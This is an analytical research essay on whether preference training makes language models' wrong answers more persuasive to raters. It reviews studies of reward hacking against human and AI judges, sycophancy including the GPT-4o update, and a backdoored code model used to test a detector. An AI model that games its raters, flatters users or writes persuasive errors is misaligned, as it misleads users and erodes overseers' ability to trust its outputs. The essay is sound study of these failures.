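A score at a chosen k depends on someone else's judgment of how much an undetected error matters relative to a correct answer. In the running example, a developer who chose k = 1 could report a gain of 7 points per 100 questions, while a critic who chose k = 5 could report a loss of 9. Hoessly warns that net benefit is arbitrary unless the threshold reflects real harms and benefits. With the break-even ratio, readers only need to decide whether their own k is above or below it.

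The ratio needs an interval because both of its parts are estimates. One way to calculate it is to test each k and keep those for which the change in value could be zero. With the counts in the earlier transition table, and treating questions as independent, the 95% interval for the break-even ratio of 2.75 is about 1.4 to 8.7. Someone can be fairly confident that the trained model is better if their k is 1, or worse if it is 10, but for k = 5 the data don't show which model is better.

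With the same proportions but only 250 questions, the interval starts at about 0.7 and has no upper limit. The rise in undetected errors is then 4.0 points with a margin of 5.2, so the true change could be zero, and the ratio grows without limit as the rise approaches zero. If undetected errors fell while approved correct answers rose, the trained model would be better however heavily undetected errors were weighted. An unbounded interval is therefore a legitimate result, and researchers shouldn't replace it with an arbitrary maximum.

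A negative ratio is ambiguous because it can mean either that both changes were improvements or that both made things worse. A study should report the two changes alongside the ratio, each with its own margin of error.

Vickers and colleagues argue that a decision-maker doesn't need confidence intervals. Someone choosing between two bus routes home should take the one with the shorter average time, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. This is sound advice for a person who knows their k and has to choose today. But readers of a published ratio have different values of k, and some of them could wait for more data. Vickers and colleagues accept that intervals can help show whether more research is needed.

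### Objections to a single exchange rate

Some harms seem impossible to trade against benefits at a fixed rate. Few people would accept a fatal dosing error in return for any number of correct trivia answers. The rate can also change with the number of errors, for instance if users abandon a tool after its third serious mistake. A company may prefer to set a limit on undetected errors. If the limit is 20% of questions, the trained model fails with 24%, however many correct answers it adds. The company then doesn't have to decide how many correct answers would make up for each error, but it still has to justify the limit.

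A more practical problem is that nobody may know how much harm an undetected error does compared with the good a correct answer does. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast irradiation, says that the profit and loss behind net benefit are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. But a rough estimate can be enough to use the break-even ratio. A hospital that knows only that an undetected error does somewhere between 50 and 500 times as much harm as a correct answer does good can still conclude that a break-even ratio of 2.75 is far too low.

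The benefit and the harm may also fall on different people. Suppose experts and beginners each ask half of the 1,000 questions. Experts approve 80 more correct answers and 10 fewer wrong ones, while beginners approve 30 more correct answers and 50 more wrong ones. The totals are still 110 more correct answers and 40 more wrong ones, but experts gain whatever the value of k, and beginners gain only if k is below 0.6. Reporting the ratio for each group would show this, although it wouldn't settle whether the experts' gain justifies the beginners' loss.

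A wrong answer can harm someone other than the user, such as a patient whose doctor relied on it, and an estimate of what errors cost can miss that harm. For example, Zellinger and Thomson estimate the cost of a diagnostic error at $333 by multiplying an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 by the estimated chance that an error leads to a lawsuit. That is roughly what an error costs the doctor or the insurer, but it leaves out the harm to patients who never sue.

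The last objection concerns ratings that developers use for further training. An undetected error then does more harm because it trains the reward model to favor similar mistakes on other questions. Correct approvals have lasting benefits too. If, for illustration, each undetected error eventually did four times its immediate harm and each correct approval twice its immediate good, the break-even ratio would fall from 2.75 to about 1.4. Real multipliers would be hard to estimate and would depend on whether t still exceeds f, as in Rad and colleagues' analysis. A ratio calculated from single answers can therefore help developers decide whether to use the model, but not whether to train the next one on the same ratings.

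## Does a higher false-positive rate show that training taught the model to mislead?

A rise in the false-positive rate, f, after preference training means that raters approved a larger share of the model's wrong answers. It does not establish that the training taught the model to mislead people, which is the conclusion Wen and colleagues draw in the title of their paper. The same rise could come from a different mix of errors, more lenient raters or a fault in the experiment.

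Here, training teaches a model to mislead if rewarding approval leads people to accept wrong answers they would otherwise have rejected. This definition doesn't assume any intent, though "mislead" can suggest that a model knows the truth and hides it. Wen and colleagues call this effect "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended" by the developers.

The researchers also tested a detector that checks a model's internal activations for signs of bad behavior. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared, but did little better than guessing on the preference-trained model. Perhaps that model had no internal sign of deceit, or perhaps the detector was designed to find a different one, so the test doesn't show whether the model intended to mislead.

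### Five premises

The argument from a higher f to misleading needs five premises:

1. Raters approve a larger share of the model's wrong answers after training.
2. The wrong answers compared are alike in difficulty and kind.
3. The raters' skill, effort and threshold for approval did not change.
4. Preference training caused the rise, not a flaw in the set-up.
5. It did so by rewarding approval, not through a general gain in fluency.

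Different evidence bears on each:

| Premise | What would support it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **More wrong answers approved** | Reliable labels and a rise too large for chance | Correct answers that the labels mark wrong |
| **Similar errors** | The same wrong claim from both models | Training that removed only the obvious mistakes |
| **Unchanged raters** | Equal verdicts on a fixed set of answers in both rounds | Less time per answer, or more approval of the fixed set |
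| **Training as the cause** | A smaller rise under a different reward | A rise that disappears once a fault is fixed |
| **Approval as the cause** | A larger rise than a reward for style alone produces | An equally large rise under a reward for style alone |

### The case from the human study

Wen and colleagues' reading experiment supports the premise about similar errors unusually well, because each question had only one wrong choice. The programming experiment supports it less, because the kind of error changed. The initial model's wrong programs typically failed a rater's first test, while the trained model's could pass all three to five of a rater's tests. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer of the slips that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Part of this change may have been real progress. In four of the paper's examples, the trained model's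 wrong program passed more of the official tests than the initial model's in two and fewer in the other two.

The evidence about the raters is fairly strong. The same people judged both models without knowing which was which, so a difference between two groups of raters can't explain the rise. Error rates also rose for most individual raters, including nine of the ten in programming. If each rater had been equally likely to get better or worse, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

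The effort measures described earlier are less informative for reading than for programming. Reading raters always used their full three minutes, which would have hidden any need for more time. A rater could have accepted a misleading argument because they ran out of time to check its quotations. Blinding makes it unlikely that raters applied a different threshold to each model, though they can still react to style.

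The best evidence about the cause is the control model, which the researchers trained on true correctness. Its false-positive rate rose much less, so reinforcement learning by itself doesn't explain the result.

A general gain in fluency isn't a very good explanation either. It should make correct answers more convincing too, but the figures recovered earlier show little or no rise in approved correct answers, although their margins of error are wide. In programming, the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex control flow, so raters relied on simple tests much like those used to reward the model.

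### How rewarding approval can spread errors

Shapira and colleagues supply a mechanism. Their idealized training, described earlier, weights each answer by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β the strength of the optimization. Let p be the share of the initial model's answers to a question that have some unwanted feature. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) among those answers, m₀ the average among the rest, and Z the average among all of them. Training changes the share by

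p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z.

The feature becomes more common exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. In the paper, the feature is agreement with a user's false belief, but the formula holds for any yes-or-no feature, including "wrong, but a rater would approve it". In that case, p is the undetected-error share.

Suppose every question has the initial mix of the running example: 50% correct answers, 20% undetected errors and 30% errors that raters catch. Suppose also that the reward treats correct answers and undetected errors alike, and that e^(βr) is only four ninths as large for caught errors. Scaled so that Z is 1, the weights are 1.2 for correct answers and undetected errors and 0.533 for caught ones. The average weight of everything except undetected errors is 0.95, so undetected errors rise by

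0.2 × 0.8 × (1.2 − 0.95) = 0.04,

or 4 points. Correct answers rise to 60% and caught errors fall to 16%, exactly as in the running example.

This reward never scores an error above a correct answer. It penalizes only the errors that raters notice, yet f rises from 40% to 60%. Such training makes the model more accurate, but by the definition above it also teaches the model to mislead, because it replaces some of the errors that raters would have caught with errors that they accept.

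When β is small, the condition depends on whether answers with the feature have the higher average reward. When β is larger and optimization is stronger, a few extreme rewards can matter more than the average. For example, suppose half of a model's answers correct a false belief, and all of these have a reward of 0.5. The other half agree with the belief, and 99% of these have a reward of 0 while 1% have a reward of 6. The share of agreeing answers falls to 49% at β = 0.1 but rises to 75% at β = 1.

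The factor p(1 − p) limits the effect. If the initial model almost never gives a persuasive wrong answer to a question, training makes such answers only slightly more common unless the reward for them is very large.

Shapira and colleagues trace the bias in the reward to the raters. If the reward model can represent the raters' choices exactly, it favors agreement on average when the average log-odds of a rater choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one are positive. Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without meeting this condition. If they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative.

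The researchers tested the theory by generating several answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. As they generated more answers per prompt, the kept answer agreed with the false belief more often on prompts where the reward had favored agreement, and less often where it had favored correction. A model trained by reinforcement learning also agreed more often than it had before that training.

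So rewarding approval can plausibly spread errors. But the theory assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimization, and the tests measured agreement with a user, not whether people accepted the answers as correct. Neither the theory nor the tests show that the condition held in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

### The re-examination of the training code

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll argue in a 2026 ICLR Blogposts re-examination that faults in the set-up may have produced much of the effect. They inspected the published code and reran part of the reading experiment.

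The reward models for the reading task received the question, the two choices and the model's argument, but not the story. They therefore couldn't check the argument against the text and could reward only how convincing it sounded.

The language model also received too little of each story, because the training code cut stories averaging about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut and full versions, and it classified 86 to 88% of the cut stories as lacking the information needed to answer the question. A model that got every answerable question right and guessed on the rest would score only 56 or 57%, unless the wording of the choices hinted at the answer.

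The published initial model chose answer B in 88.5% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models gave the same letter about 98% of the time. Much of the training apparently consisted of building arguments for an answer the model hadn't worked out from the text.

In programming, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense code, which could partly explain why the trained model's programs were harder to read.

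The researchers then repaired the general QA set-up. They gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 8B, and had the model reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Reward hacking, which they define here as a rising reward with falling correctness, disappeared. (The training curve in their appendix runs from 36% to 70%. A score of 36% is worse than guessing between two choices, probably because responses without a final answer counted as wrong.)

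This is good evidence that a model can learn to answer correctly from such a reward when both have the text. It is weaker evidence about what caused the original result, because several things changed at once. Chandna and colleagues also did a run that left the text out again but kept the newer model and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the reward hacking didn't return. That is hard to reconcile with their statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for it. The model or the prompts must have mattered too.

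No one rated the repaired model's answers either. It was still wrong 28% of the time, and those errors may have been more persuasive than the initial model's. Since wrong answers fell from 51% to 28%, undetected errors must also have fallen unless f grew by a factor of more than 1.8, which would have taken it from the 46.7% in the original general QA comparison to above 85%. A smaller rise in f is compatible with the repaired result.

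The repair also covered only one of the three set-ups. The task-specific reward model had the same flaw, so a similar repair might well help there. Truncation is a less convincing explanation in programming, where most problem descriptions were complete and the reward came from running the code. Even the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the programming result.

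### The authors' response

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues responded that the limited information was deliberate, since people with little time can't check a long text and judges in some earlier experiments didn't have the whole story. They also said that truncation is common in reinforcement learning software, and that they had never prompted the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. Wen and colleagues don't appear to have published a later reply.

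Chandna and colleagues object that the earlier judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations, and that the paper never mentions the missing text. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the language model's inputs, even though that model saw part of it. Readers could easily have taken the omission for shorthand.

The comparison with hurried people is only partly apt, because the human raters in the study had the passage in front of them and the reward model did not. This made the reward model a poor imitation of the raters, but arguments that training had optimized for it still persuaded people who could check the passage.

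### What the dispute leaves unchanged

Faults in the training code don't change the ratings. The raters accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, so the split of the approval gain into correct answers and undetected errors describes what happened whether or not the code was faulty. The premises about the errors and the raters likewise depend on other evidence.

The faults also don't refute the claim that this training made these models' errors more persuasive. They help explain it, since a model that can't find the right answer can still earn a higher reward with a better argument. But they greatly weaken any inference from this result to ordinary preference training, in which developers would try to give both models the material they need. The models were also small and are now old, so the result is a poor guide to how often current training has this effect.

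### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that a reward based partly on people's reactions can go wrong in a real product. OpenAI later said that the update's changes, including a new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company had no specific test for sycophancy before the launch, and the results of its other behavior tests generally looked good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

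Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for user feedback has led to misleading behavior in practice, but they distinguish it from training on hired raters' judgments. Shapira and colleagues suggest why the difference could matter. People who rate answers to their own questions may believe a mistake in the question and reward a model for agreeing with it, while an independent rater is less likely to. They didn't test this conjecture. The misleading behavior seen in practice makes it more plausible that training taught the model to mislead, but it doesn't show that undetected errors rose.

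### Evidence from newer models

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, with a newer model and without the missing text. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics problems. One version was rewarded when a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its answer correct, and another when its answer matched the reference.

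When the model was trained on the judge's reward, its accuracy on new problems rose to a peak of about 73%, then fell while the reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts became less and less correlated with the truth as the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The version trained on correctness peaked at about 77%. How a rise in approval splits into more correct answers and more undetected errors can therefore depend on when the developer stops training.

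In a third version, a copy of the model criticized each solution before the judge decided, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. This suggests that the decline came from the judge's blind spots rather than from reinforcement learning in general. But the researchers had to limit the critic's word count because, in early tests, the judge sided with long critiques almost every time. The judge was also a language model throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have responded.

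Recent human studies tend to vary the presentation of answers instead of the training. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates eight answers from DeepSeek R1 to hard entrance-exam problems, half of them wrong. There were 25 people in each group. The published figures imply these approval rates:

| What people saw | t | f |
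|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 61% | 53% |
| **Answer and an argument for it** | 75% | 58% |
| **Answer and the model's reasoning** | 76% | 55% |
| **Answer and arguments for and against** | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues found that one-sided explanations raised approval of correct answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by only 5. With about 100 wrong answers per group, a difference in f has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the 5-point rise could be due to chance. The figures therefore don't establish their conclusion that such explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The study does suggest that presentation can change approval without any change to the model or its answers, so the fluency explanation needs its own control.

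### An experiment that would separate the premises

A better test would start with one recent model, give it complete questions and source texts, and train copies of it with three different rewards:

- **Approval:** a reward model that has learned from the verdicts of time-limited human raters, with access to the same texts as those raters.
- **Correctness:** the ground truth.
- **Style:** scores for clarity and polish from people who don't judge whether the answer is right. The model has to keep the initial model's answer, so training can change only the presentation.

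Wen and colleagues used the approval and correctness rewards but not the style reward. Kenton and colleagues did the same with an AI judge. Each reward needs several training runs, because a single run may be unusual. The copies should also end up about equally far from the initial model, or a difference in f might only reflect how much training changed each copy.

The wrong answers must also match, so researchers could compare questions on which the initial model and all the trained copies make the same wrong claim. Training with the correctness reward may leave few such questions, so researchers could also instruct every copy to argue for the same wrong claim. They should keep the two sets of results separate, because arguing for a wrong claim on instruction is different from making a mistake.

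The same blinded raters would then see answers from every copy in random order. The mix would include a fixed set of answers that reappears in later sessions, to show whether the raters' threshold has changed. The study would also record how long they spend and what they check. Detecting a rise in f from 40% to 50% with 80% power requires about 385 wrong answers per reward, if each gets one independent rating. Matching the errors would reduce that number, while differences between training runs would increase it.

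The possible results would point to different explanations:

| Where f rises above the initial model's | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| **Only with the approval reward** | Rewarding approval taught the model to mislead |
| **Equally with the approval and style rewards** | More polished presentation |
| **With all three rewards** | Something the runs share, such as reinforcement learning itself |

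If the false-positive rate rose with both the approval and style rewards, but more with approval, polish would probably account for part of the increase. The errors would do just as much harm if raters missed them because of polish, but the remedy might be different. Rewriting every answer in the same plain style before rating could remove the effect of polish, but it wouldn't remove fabricated evidence or a bug that simple tests miss.

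Under the correctness reward, f may be low because raters reject wrong answers they can't follow, as apparently happened in the reading control of Wen and colleagues. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training only for correctness produced the least legible reasoning, about 2 points below the original model's on a scale scored by another AI. If t is low too, a low f doesn't necessarily mean that the model's errors are easier to recognize.

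To address the dispute over the training code, researchers could repeat the approval training with truncated stories and a reward model that can't see them, changing nothing else. If f rose only in those runs, the missing text would be the likely cause. If f rose just as much with complete stories, the faults in the original code would no longer be a good reason to expect ordinary preference training to avoid the problem.
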